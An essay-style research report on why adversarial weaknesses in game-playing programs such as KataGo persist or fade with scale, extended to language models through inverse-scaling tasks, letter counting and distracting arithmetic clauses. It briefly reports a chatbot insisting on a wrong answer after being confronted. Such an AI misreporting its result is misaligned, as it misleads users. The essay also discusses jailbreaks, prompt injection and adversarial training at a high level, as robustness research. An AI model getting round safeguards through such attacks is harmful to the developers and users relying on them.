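In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, one point better than losing, and scissors would have won, two points better. So in the next round it plays paper with probability one-third and scissors with probability two-thirds. The strategy keeps changing as the opponent adapts, but its average over all rounds approaches one-third for each option, which no opponent can exploit. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average always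 approaches an unexploitable strategy.

This method worked extremely well in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The game is small enough to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. In 2015, researchers used a version of the method to bring exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. An exact calculation is much stronger evidence than a failed attack because it covers every possible opponent.

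No-limit hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, so programs have to simplify it, and the guarantee no longer applies to the full game. Programs based on regret minimisation have beaten professionals, but how exploitable they are is much less certain. One common test searches a short way ahead for the best response and uses a simple rule to estimate what happens afterwards. Timbers and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on which bet sizes the attacker considers. Against the same program, changing the bet sizes moved the attacker's result from a loss of 0.87 big blinds per hand to a win of 0.05 in one case, and from a win of 0.50 to a win of 3.76 in another. A loss of 3.76 is about five times what a player loses on average by folding every hand (0.75).

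AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league of opponents instead. Its main agents learned to beat the whole league, while other agents, called exploiters, trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The main agents then trained against the exploiters. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence that Tseng and colleagues used for KataGo, but with a larger and more varied set of opponents.

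AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level against people in StarCraft II in 2019. Its main agents trained against exploiters, which adapted to attack them, but the main agents could learn from those attacks. Beating these exploiters therefore doesn't show how AlphaStar would do against a new one trained after AlphaStar's training had ended. Jane Street suggested that weaknesses similar to those of Go programs had kept AlphaStar from becoming clearly superhuman.

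Some later work does test finished agents with new attackers. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an exploiter against the highest-rated agent from each of several training methods. Almost all of the agents trained with two-player methods, which included leagues, were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone. This is encouraging, but a stronger attacker might still exploit them.

Ordinary self-play can reduce exploitability too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, a bidding game with hidden numbers. In the three-player game, a trained attacker earned about 1.0 units per round against two copies of an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against more experienced versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. More training therefore made Solly much harder for this attacker to exploit, although a better attacker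 might have earned more.

Beating everyone does not show that a program is robust. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game in which players can see only part of the map. They used plain self-play, without a league, for seven days on four GPUs. The agent won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player. The first opponent had 256 games in which to look for a weakness, but an attacker trained against a frozen copy of the agent could play millions. The main evaluation used only people and earlier bots.

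## What separates blind spots that fade from those that last

The horizon effect in chess and misread ladders in Go both became smaller problems as programs got more search or more training. Other weaknesses shrank only when people added examples or wrote special code, and new versions of the cyclic attack kept working even then. Four explanations could account for the difference:

1. Programs learn to handle situations that come up often in training and cost them games.
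2. Programs learn an answer if the search they can afford during training finds it.
3. Programs master a whole class of situations if learning some of them teaches them the rest.
4. A weakness remains a problem if an opponent can bring the situation about at will.

More than one of these could be true, and the game cases give some idea of how much each one matters.

### How often the situation arises

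Ladders affect a large share of Go games, even when nobody plays them out, so self-play gives a network constant practice with them. Large rings are much rarer. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer about the cyclic attack, Wu guessed that they occur in less than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are safe for some other reason. He thinks a notable one comes up in top professional play only every few years, and commentators usually treat it as news.

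KataGo had probably encountered far fewer than 50,000 rings by the time of the attack, though nobody seems to have published a count. It would have encountered about 50,000 if rings had appeared in 0.1% of the more than 50 million games it had played. When the developers started a few tenths of a percent of games from positions with rings, KataGo's judgement of many rings changed dramatically within two months. Wu takes this as a sign that rings had previously been much rarer than that.

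Seeding is also the closest thing to an experiment on frequency. The developers kept the same training method but changed where a tiny share of the games started, and many of the errors went away. Frequency may not explain all of the improvement, because Wu chose the positions by hand, which made the new examples more instructive as well as more common.

Whether a blind spot fades depends on how often the situation comes up in the program's own training. Professionals play the Flying Dagger openings, for example, but KataGo's self-play rarely reached the variations it misjudged. For the blind spot to fade, the situation also has to hurt the program's results, and shapes like the one in the gift attack are usually harmless.

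Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron* shows how much a network can learn when someone makes a strange situation common in its training. In the Go Magic interview, Wu explains that the problem contains a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture on the next move but mustn't capture too early. This is so unusual that he calls an ordinary Go program "basically hopeless" at it. After Wu's week of special training, volunteers continued for months. The interviewer mentions a total of about eleven months and a main line of 205 moves.

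Frequent practice isn't enough to remove a blind spot. In Nim, every training game started from the same position, but the network trained on seven heaps still learned almost nothing useful.

### Whether search finds the answer

KataGo's policy learns to imitate its search, so it can't learn much from a search that gets the answer wrong. In positions with rings, KataGo often needs hundreds of thousands of visits to find the saving move. A self-play program has to make millions of moves and can't use that many visits on each one.

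Early searches couldn't reach the end of long ladders either, but a network can learn ladders gradually, which may not be true of rings. A ladder repeats the same pair of moves along a diagonal, and a small search can follow a short one to the end. Learning short ladders makes the policy better at ladder moves, so the next search can follow a slightly longer one. Facebook AI reports that ELF OpenGo needed more training for each increase in ladder length, which fits this explanation well.

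The method a network learns for the tiny ring around an eye may be useless for a ring that covers a quarter of the board. In seven-heap Nim, even a very long search found no winning first move, so it gave the network almost nothing to learn from.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the gift attack. A short search exposes the trap, but the network kept making the error until Wu added examples, because it learns from search only about positions that come up in training.

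Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found the exploits that are easy to discover. If they are right, the weaknesses left in a mature program are mostly ones that self-play rarely reaches or that the program's search can't solve, so we shouldn't expect more of the same training to remove them as easily as it removed the earlier ones.

### Whether one variant teaches the rest

According to Wu, the cyclic weakness arises because capturing races that involve rings are both rare and varied. Ordinary capturing races in Go also vary enormously, and some are hard even for lifelong professionals, but they come up often enough that self-play explores them reasonably well. What the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to races that involve rings, and rings are too rare for it to learn them separately. As a result, it makes many errors, including some in positions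 that people find simple.

Wu gives an example of a rule that works for ordinary groups but can fail for a ring. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to an eye, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. But if a group forms a loop through two such eyes, its stones are also connected the other way round the loop, so the opponent can't cut any of them off, and both eyes are real. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. It confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. Wu thinks networks need many more examples, covering many more combinations of features.

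According to Wu, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. But he considers the basic problem unsolved, because it will still misjudge some combination of large ring, liberty count and eye type.

A network has much less to learn about ladders than about rings. The Leela Zero network that Haoxing Du studied needed a separate mechanism for each of the four diagonal directions, but these mechanisms worked for ladders of different lengths and in different places. Learning four mechanisms is therefore enough to handle most simple ladders, whereas nine rounds of training on rings didn't prepare a network for the tenth attack.

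A commenter in the same discussion as Wu suggested a different reason why training might never fix rings. The network may not learn to recognise rings in general, but only to play carefully in the top left corner, where the current attacker builds them. The attacker would then move to the top right, the network would learn to play carefully there and stop doing so in the top left, and this would continue forever.

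The nine rounds of attack and defence were more encouraging, because the victims stayed resistant to earlier adversaries. But their training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, and Tseng and colleagues think this may be why the resistance lasted. Over many more rounds, developers might have to keep old attacks in the data permanently.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that training could fix, or it might have a huge number of errors that new attackers can keep finding. The later experiments suggest something closer to the second possibility, although most of the errors found so far involve rings.

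### Whether an opponent can bring it about

A weakness that comes up once in a million games hardly matters if nobody can cause it. No one can steer a normal game into problem 120, so KataGo could misjudge it forever without losing a game because of it. But an opponent using the cyclic attack can produce a ring in almost every game, so the rarity of rings in normal play no longer protects KataGo.

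People can also do this, not just trained adversaries. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, told a livestream audience that people can now beat the top programs by pretending to play stupidly. He said chaotic moves lead the program along until it gradually collapses, even when it has a nine-stone handicap in its favor, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this bug. His description sounds like the cyclic attack, but he doesn't name it. It's hard to know how much of this applies to the newest KataGo networks.

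Ladders are harder to use against a program than rings are. Ju and colleagues collected ladder positions from human games because there is no established strategy for producing them, as there is for rings. An opponent can often start a ladder, but whether it matters depends on stones across the board and on whether the program misjudges that particular case. Wang's team also points out that developers have created countermeasures for both ladders and the Flying Dagger, so players can't use either to beat KataGo consistently.

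An opponent's control over which situations arise explains why a misjudgement can still lose games after it has become very rare, though not why the network makes it. Developers can also use this control in training, where an opponent that can create a rare situation at will can make it common. AlphaStar's exploiters had this role.

The table compares eight of the cases. Some entries are judgement calls, particularly in the column on whether learning to handle one variant of a blind spot helps with the others.

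| Case | Common and costly in training? | Affordable search finds the answer? | One variant teaches the rest? | Opponent can bring it about? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ladders | Yes | Short ones first, then longer ones | Mostly | Sometimes | Mostly faded with training and larger networks |
| Horizon effect in chess | Yes | Yes, as search gets deeper | Not necessary, because search solves each case | Sometimes | Mostly faded with better search |
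| Large rings | No | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Lasted; seeding fixed most known positions |
| Gift attack | No | Yes, with enough visits | Unknown | Yes | Added examples stopped the known attack |
| Passing exploit | Probably not | Yes, with 32 visits | Unknown | Yes | A little search or a hand-written rule stopped it |
| Flying Dagger | No | Rarely, because the policy ignores the key moves | Unknown | Often | Added examples fixed the known errors |
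| *Igo Hatsuyoron* 120 | No | No | Unknown | No | Much better after special training |
| Seven-heap Nim | Yes | No | No | Often | The network didn't learn it at the size tested |

Ladders and the horizon effect faded the most without targeted repairs, and both were common problems that search could increasingly solve. Nim was also common, but search couldn't solve it. The gift attack was easy for search but too rare in training. So a blind spot seems to fade without targeted repairs only if the problem is common and search can solve it. If the problem takes many forms, how much of it the program learns then depends on how well lessons from some forms carry over to others. With only eight cases, though, we can't tell how much each explanation matters.

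### A simple model of rare variants

As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from KataGo, suppose that a variant of some weakness appears in a fraction f of training games. N games then contain about fN examples of it. In 100 million games, a situation that appears in one game in ten produces about ten million examples. A variant that appears in one game in 100 million produces one on average, and the chance that it never appears is about e⁻¹, or 37%.

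Suppose the program needs 100 examples to learn a variant. With a hundred times more training, it sees about 100 examples of the rare variant and learns it. But an attacker can switch to a variant that appears in one game in ten billion, which the program has seen about once.

To compare ordinary games with attacks, suppose the weakness has three groups of variants. Each group as a whole appears in one game in 10,000, but the groups whose individual variants are rarer contain many more of them.

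| Number of variants | Frequency of each | Examples of each in 100 million games | In 10 billion games | In 1 trillion games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

After 100 million games, the program hasn't learned any of these variants, and three in every 10,000 ordinary games include one that it misjudges. That rate falls to two in 10,000 after ten billion games and one in 10,000 after a trillion, a total drop of two-thirds. But 10 million of the 10.1 million variants, or about 99%, still work for an attacker who can produce them.

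Scale looks hopeless here, largely because the model so far assumes that examples of one variant don't help the program learn any other. Suppose instead that each example of one variant is worth a thousandth of an example of every other variant. The first 100 million games include about 30,000 with some variant, which adds the equivalent of 30 examples to each variant, too few for the program to learn it. With a hundred times more training, it adds 3,000, and the program learns all 10.1 million variants at once, including ones it has never seen.

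So even a little carry-over can let scale remove the whole weakness, if it reaches every variant. KataGo's results suggest that it doesn't, because training on some rings didn't protect it from larger, more oblong ones. Carry-over is probably strong between similar rings and very weak between others. A larger network might spread it more evenly, in which case the forecast would be much better.

The model also leaves out how much computation an attacker needs. Attackers can train towards whatever works instead of waiting for a variant to come up by chance, but finding a rarer variant might still take more computation. If the amount needed rises fast enough, scale could protect a program in practice even though weaknesses remain. In the KataGo experiments, attacks got harder but still took much less computation than training the victim.

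### Does skill remove cycles?

There is a theoretical reason to expect better programs to be harder to exploit. A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, so a player who keeps learning to beat the last strategy can cycle forever. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy have many such cycles among mediocre strategies but few among very good ones. With skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, such a game is shaped like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

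They prove that the middle is extremely wide by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each strategy has a number, and each player uses its early moves as a code to tell the other its number. The players then cooperate to produce the result that a prearranged table gives for those two numbers. If the table makes every strategy beat the ones before it, except that the last loses to number 1, the strategies form a cycle. The players can use half the board to exchange at least 1,000 bits (yes-or-no choices) each before the result is settled, which is enough for 2^1000 numbers.

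Nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't show that cycles disappear near the top. That is a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues tested on nine games. Other researchers have found the same pattern in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the most cycles among players who won between 40% and 60% of the time, and fewer among stronger and weaker players.

But results like these include only the strategies that researchers happen to collect. Data from ordinary play wouldn't include a program trained for thousands of GPU-days to beat one particular opponent. Such a program creates a cycle even at KataGo's level, because the cyclic adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

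This creates a problem for the formal version of the theory, which sorts strategies into layers. Everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, so strategies that beat each other in a cycle must all be in the same layer. That puts KataGo in the same layer as the adversary and the novice Tony Wang. The theory could still be correct about nearly perfect play, but then KataGo isn't close enough to perfect play for the theory to apply to it.

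Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that, in a game with layers, a program will keep improving if it learns to beat every member of a large enough population of opponents. The population has to be at least as large as the lowest layer that any of its members occupies. If one layer of Go contains everything from a novice to KataGo, no realistic population is large enough. A smaller, varied population might still work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

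"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" warns that learning programs might be a special case, because training can produce strategies that meet the training goal but are highly exploitable. It cites the exploits people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. So the spinning top is probably a reasonable guide to results between ordinary players, but it's a poor reason to expect a strong program to resist an attacker.

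In some games, plain self-play does better than methods designed to prevent cycling. *GARIP* (2026) measures exploitability by training a new opponent against a frozen program. In one board game where self-play didn't cycle, the new opponent won 25% of its games against the program trained by plain self-play and 43% or more against programs trained with the anti-cycling methods. These were short training runs in much simpler settings than full-size Go, but they suggest that self-play is not always the problem.

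### Does robustness need bigger networks?

A different theory suggests that current networks may be too small to be robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) study networks that fit their training data very closely, including some of its random noise. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. If L is small, a tiny change to an image cannot greatly change the output.

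Suppose there are n training examples, each described by d numbers, and the network has p parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

L ≥ √(nd / p).

To keep L from growing with the size of the problem, p has to be about nd. Fitting the data at all takes only about n parameters, so fitting it smoothly takes about d times as many.

The proof works by counting possible networks. Under the paper's assumptions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so it is very unlikely to match many random labels. For a fixed function, the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a realistic chance of matching all the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

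Bubeck and Sellke compare this law with experiments on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, but they assume that the images vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways. The law then requires about one million to nine million parameters. In the experiments, networks became robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters, which roughly matches the prediction. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate that 10 to 100 billion parameters are needed, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. They call this comparison highly speculative.

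If they are right, some failures that look permanent could disappear once networks are large enough. But the theorem only gives a minimum size, and doesn't show that a network of that size will be robust or that ordinary training will find the robust version. The minimum also depends on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption that smooth functions are nearly constant over most of the data, and finds that about one parameter per training example may be enough. For ImageNet that would be about 14 million, which networks passed long ago, so a lack of parameters couldn't explain why they aren't robust. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the law to the measures of error that most classifiers train on, but this doesn't settle how many parameters a real problem needs.

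The theory fits Go poorly. The theorem requires a network to fit the noise in its training data, but KataGo's networks probably can't, because they train on far more positions than they have parameters.

Smoothness is also the wrong goal in Go, because one stone can completely change the correct evaluation of a position. A good network has to reverse its judgement when a ladder breaker appears on the diagonal and ignore the same stone one line away. KataGo's evaluation of a ring does change too much when someone swaps a single stone to break the ring, but a smoother network might be worse at ladders. The network has to learn which small changes matter, and more parameters can help only if training contains enough information to distinguish those changes from the ones that don't.

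### The sorting rule

The game cases suggest a rule for guessing whether scale alone will remove a failure. It probably will if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The situation is common in training, and getting it wrong costs the system something there.
2. The computation available in training can find the right answer, or the training signal reliably reveals it.
3. The situation has few important variants, or learning some of them teaches the system the rest.

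If any condition fails, scale will probably leave part of the weakness in place. That part may be too rare to matter on ordinary inputs, but if an opponent can trigger it at will, attacks will probably keep working.

Scaling alone doesn't add new data aimed at the failure. Adding such data meets the first condition and can work very well, but the third condition determines whether the repair also protects against new versions of the failure.

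People can check these conditions before they know what the next system will do. They can estimate how often a situation occurs in the training data. They can give an existing system far more time on a sample of the problems it fails and count how many it then solves. To measure carry-over, they can train it on half of the known variants of a failure and test it on the other half, preferably with halves that look quite different. They can also pay a small team to try to cause the failure on purpose.

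For language models, the rule predicts that scale will remove most errors on common tasks with checkable answers, such as basic arithmetic. Arithmetic comes up constantly, a program can check the answers, and the same method works for any pair of numbers. Mistakes about obscure facts should fade more slowly. A fact that appears only once in the training data gives a model little to learn from, thinking for longer usually can't recover it, and learning one obscure fact rarely teaches another. The error rate should fall as models grow, starting with the better-known facts, but shouldn't reach zero.

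The forecast is worse for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. Attackers can word or disguise a request in countless ways, most of which never occur in normal use, and they choose which to try. If the rule holds, developers will be able to stop almost any fixed jailbreak by training on it, but attackers who adapt will keep finding others, though each new attack may take more work than the last. As models improve, their ordinary error rates should therefore fall much faster than the success rate of adaptive attacks.

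The rule would be wrong if larger models became very hard to jailbreak, even for attackers who adapt, without being trained to resist attacks. It would also be wrong if common, checkable errors survived several generations of much larger models.

### Objections to applying the rule to language models

The largest language models probably have trillions of parameters, at least ten thousand times as many as KataGo's 60-block network. Larger networks might learn more general concepts from fewer examples, which would improve carry-over and make the pessimistic version of the frequency model wrong. The Go experiments can't rule this out, because nobody has trained a Go network anywhere near that size. On the other hand, Go is also far narrower than the range of things people ask language models to do, and KataGo's networks are already large enough for superhuman play, which wasn't enough to make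 them robust. The difference in size is a good reason to treat the forecast as tentative, particularly the part about carry-over.

Language models also learn mostly from text by millions of people, whereas KataGo learned by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect caused its blind spot for rings. Human text is far more varied than self-play games and includes plenty of lies, tricks and arguments. But variety helps only if it includes the situations an attacker would create. Ju and colleagues found that a network trained on human games can misjudge rings too, probably because people rarely build large ones. Ordinary writing similarly contains few of the strange inputs an attacker might design for a particular model.

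The difference is also shrinking, because developers now train language models through self-play against attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a method in which an attacking model keeps learning while the defending models learn to resist it. The defenders' resistance to prompt injections, instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input, rose fairly steadily on tests outside the training data. Attackers that kept learning also produced more robust defenders than frozen attackers. This is better than the usual result in Go, but the improvement came from adversarial training rather than scale alone. The rule allows for such improvement if the lessons carry over, and the real test is a new attacker who trains against the finished model.

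Unlike KataGo, a language model can reason in words, write a program to check its answer, or notice that a request looks suspicious. Wang and colleagues compare KataGo's search to this sort of reflection, and even very long searches didn't stop the cyclic attack. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because KataGo's search uses the same faulty evaluation at every step, while a language model could count a ring's liberties with a few lines of code. Reasoning should help a lot when the model can check its answer independently, but less when the attacker has misled it about the task, since it may then reason carefully towards the wrong goal.

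A language model can also refuse, while KataGo has to move or pass. Refusing helps if the model can tell that something is wrong. KataGo's win estimate usually stays very high until the ring is almost lost, so being able to refuse wouldn't have helped it. Developers could make a model refuse more often, but then it would also turn away more ordinary users.

A company can also watch for attacks and change its model or filters within days, whereas Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed program, which they consider the common case. This may be the most important practical difference. But updates don't help anyone running an old copy of an open model, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Updates also depend on people continuing to find and fix attacks, so they are no evidence that the next model will be robust without that work.

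Tseng and colleagues think Go is an unusually easy place to build a robust system, which is a reply to the objection that Go and language are too different to compare. Go programs are far better than people, and the rules decide who won. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, while someone attacking a language model can write anything, often add images or files, and sometimes plant text on websites for the model to read. Playing Go well also doesn't fundamentally conflict with resisting attacks, whereas a language model that refuses anything risky becomes less useful. They argue that if developers can't make a system robust in Go, doing so in more open settings will probably be even harder.

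That argument is persuasive about the number of possible attacks. But one captured ring can decide a whole game of Go, while many mistakes by a language model do little damage, and other safeguards can catch some of the rest. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The comparison is therefore a better guide to whether attacks will exist than to how much harm they will do.

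Finally, the rule comes from cases whose outcomes were already known. With three conditions and only eight cases, some rule was likely to fit. The cases are also not a fair sample, because researchers write papers about striking weaknesses in strong programs, and few people record the ones that disappear. Many of the unrecorded ones may have been rare and varied, like rings, and scale may have fixed them anyway. Answering this objection requires forecasts made in advance.

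KataGo's 2026 transformers, which nobody seems to have attacked yet, are a good test of the rule. The possible rings are as varied as before, so the rule predicts that a newly trained adversary will still find a cyclic attack that wins at least half its games against them at 4,096 visits, with much less training compute than KataGo used. If several serious attempts with about as much compute as the earlier attacks all failed, either scale or the new design would have reduced the vulnerability more than the rule predicts.

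## Language models on ordinary inputs: which errors scale removed

If the sorting rule is right, scale should remove errors on tasks that come up often in training, have answers that training can check, and can all be solved by the same method. Rising benchmark scores are weak evidence for this, because people tend to build benchmarks around skills they expect to improve. A harder test is a set of tasks that researchers collected because larger models did worse on them.

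### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Each entry needed at least 300 questions and evidence that larger GPT-3 models did worse on them. The organisers then ran the entries on other model families, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one family. They also hired people to answer a sample of the questions, and these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

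Eleven of the 99 entries won a third prize. None won a higher one, largely because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in practice. Here are three of the winners:

- *Memo Trap* asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and starts it with "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models more often chose "fonder".
- *NeQA* adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. One asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Larger models more often chose "dog".
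- *Hindsight Neglect* asks whether a bet was a good decision. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. On average he would lose 0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = $46.70, so the bet was a mistake. But the prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. Larger models followed that pattern and approved of the bet.

McKenzie and colleagues think many of these tasks contain an easier task that gives the wrong answer. A small model can't handle the format of the beagle question, so it guesses and scores about 50%. A medium-sized model that correctly matches animals to categories 90% of the time but ignores the "not" would score 10%. A large model that also handles the "not" would score 90%. Leela Zero's play on ladders followed a similar path, since the medium-sized networks started a broken ladder that the smallest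 ones avoided.

### How the trends reversed

These results are now dated, and some of the trends reversed almost at once. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a Google model family with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As PaLM grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

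A reversal doesn't mean that a model has solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on three tasks that Wei and colleagues count as reversed, including Memo Trap and NeQA. But when Wei and colleagues put a single solved example in the prompt for the four tasks that still showed declines, accuracy either stayed flat or recovered in the largest model.

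In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, three models that can reason in words before they answer. They varied how long the models reasoned, not their size.

| Task | PaLM as it grew (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then rose | 100% | Most near-perfect |
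| Modus Tollens (a simple logical inference) | Fell, then rose | Near-perfect | Above 98% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Rose | Near-perfect | Most near-perfect |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful new information) | Fell | Good | Reasoning length made no difference |
| NeQA | Fell, then rose | Not tested | Reasoning length made no difference |
| Resisting Correction (copying a sentence, typos included) | Fell, then rose | Not tested | Longer reasoning helped all three |
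| Redefine (using a new meaning for a symbol) | Fell | Not tested | Longer reasoning helped one, others stable |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a repeated pattern) | Fell | Mixed | Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Memo Trap | Fell, then rose | Worse than guessing | Reasoning helped two and hurt Claude Sonnet 4 |

The rule would have predicted success on the first three tasks, and all three errors did fade. Each task has one method that works for every question, and textbooks contain many similar problems with correct answers. Modus Tollens is a poor test, though, because the correct answer is always "Yes". A small model that answers "Yes" to everything scores 100%, so the early fall in accuracy may not have been a loss of skill.

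The rule predicts a worse outcome for Memo Trap. In ordinary text, "Absence makes the heart grow" is nearly always followed by "fonder", so training to predict the next word rewards the mistake. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3 but did worse than every GPT-3 model on this task, which fits the prediction. Later training that rewards models for following instructions should help, but it didn't at first. On Resisting Correction, two of the early model families with such training got worse with size more steeply than the others. By 2025, longer reasoning helped at least one of the three models on each of Memo Trap, Resisting Correction, Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression, although it hurt Claude Sonnet 4 on Memo Trap.

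The evidence doesn't settle whether scale removed the errors on NeQA. It should have, because negation is common in text and ignoring it leads to bad predictions. But PaLM had barely begun to recover at its largest size, and a flat trend with longer reasoning could mean that accuracy was already high or that reasoning didn't help.

PaLM is the best evidence about scale itself, since its versions shared a design and differed mainly in size and amount of training. The later models were also trained in different ways, and developers may have trained them on the questions, which the organisers had published. McKenzie and colleagues expected larger models to keep doing worse on one winning task, prompt injection, but that task involves an attacker.

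### Counting letters

Language models used to be notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that software first cuts text into tokens, common chunks that might be whole words or parts of words, and gives the model a number for each instead of its letters. A model that receives "straw" and "berry" as two numbers has to have learned how each is spelled to count the r's. Go networks had similar trouble with ladders until developers supplied the answers as inputs.

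Under the rule, size alone should improve letter counting only slowly, because letter counts rarely matter in ordinary text and a model gets little practice. Training on the task should help quickly and carry over to new words, because a program can check the answers and the same method (spell the word out, then count) works for any word.

Scale has reduced letter-counting errors. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on how many letters a word or random string has. Accuracy rose from 69.8% with 2 billion parameters to 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. The developers might have trained these models on similar questions, but that alone wouldn't explain why the larger ones did better.

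Tokens are only part of the difficulty, because models also have trouble keeping count. Across the models that Larni and colleagues tested without reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that fit in one token and 46.2% for words that needed six or more. But *CharBench*, a 2025 benchmark on which models averaged 50.3%, found that errors in counting a particular letter were linked only weakly to tokens and much more strongly to the number of times the letter occurred.

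Training on the famous "strawberry" question seems to have fixed mainly that question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models answered it correctly in November 2025 but failed on variants that were easy to find. Gemini, for example, gave a wrong answer when the word was misspelled with an extra r and a stray parenthesis. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Similarly, KataGo's first repairs stopped the original attack but not new versions of it. In this case, the rule predicted more carry-over than occurred.

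Reasoning lets a model spell the word out. With reasoning, accuracy on the longest words in Larni and colleagues' test was 75%, although the set of models was partly different. But reasoning doesn't always help. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it.

A short program counts letters correctly every time, so a model that can run code doesn't need to be good at counting, as long as it uses that tool. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode insists that "seventeen" has three e's, even after spelling it out. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode ran on an older model, which could have passed the question to a stronger one but didn't. The video therefore isn't evidence about OpenAI's best models, but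 it shows that an error can remain in a product after a fix exists.

Larni and colleagues also tested a much harder task, in which the model must return the exact characters between two given positions in a long text. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 both scored 0.5%, and the best model tested scored 6.75%. A one-line program can do this, but people almost never write text that requires it, and a model has to keep count through thousands of characters. The rule predicts that size alone won't help much, and so far it hasn't.

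### Arithmetic with irrelevant sentences

A well-known school problem goes roughly like this. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. If the problem adds that two of the eggs she sells are slightly smaller than the others, the answer is still $18, but a model that tends to use every number might subtract two more eggs and answer $14.

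Researchers first built large tests of this kind in 2023. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes how an early one, GSM-IC, added plausible but irrelevant sentences to school math problems, which often misled models. Giving the models solved examples or training them further did little to fix this. Qu and Gomes (2026) report in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* that one added clause cut accuracy by up to 65% in a later test by Mirzadeh and colleagues.

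Qu and Gomes looked for the cause inside Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024. They found that its 80 layers work in a rough order, first dropping story details such as names, then choosing the operations, then filling in the numbers, and finally calculating. The irrelevant clause disrupts the choice of operations. A small set of attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) performs this step, and some of them counteract the wrong choice. When Qu and Gomes strengthened those heads, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed. So the model had some ability to ignore the clause, but it was too weak. This is stronger evidence than the study of KataGo's ring channels, because Qu and Gomes changed the suspected parts and measured the effect.

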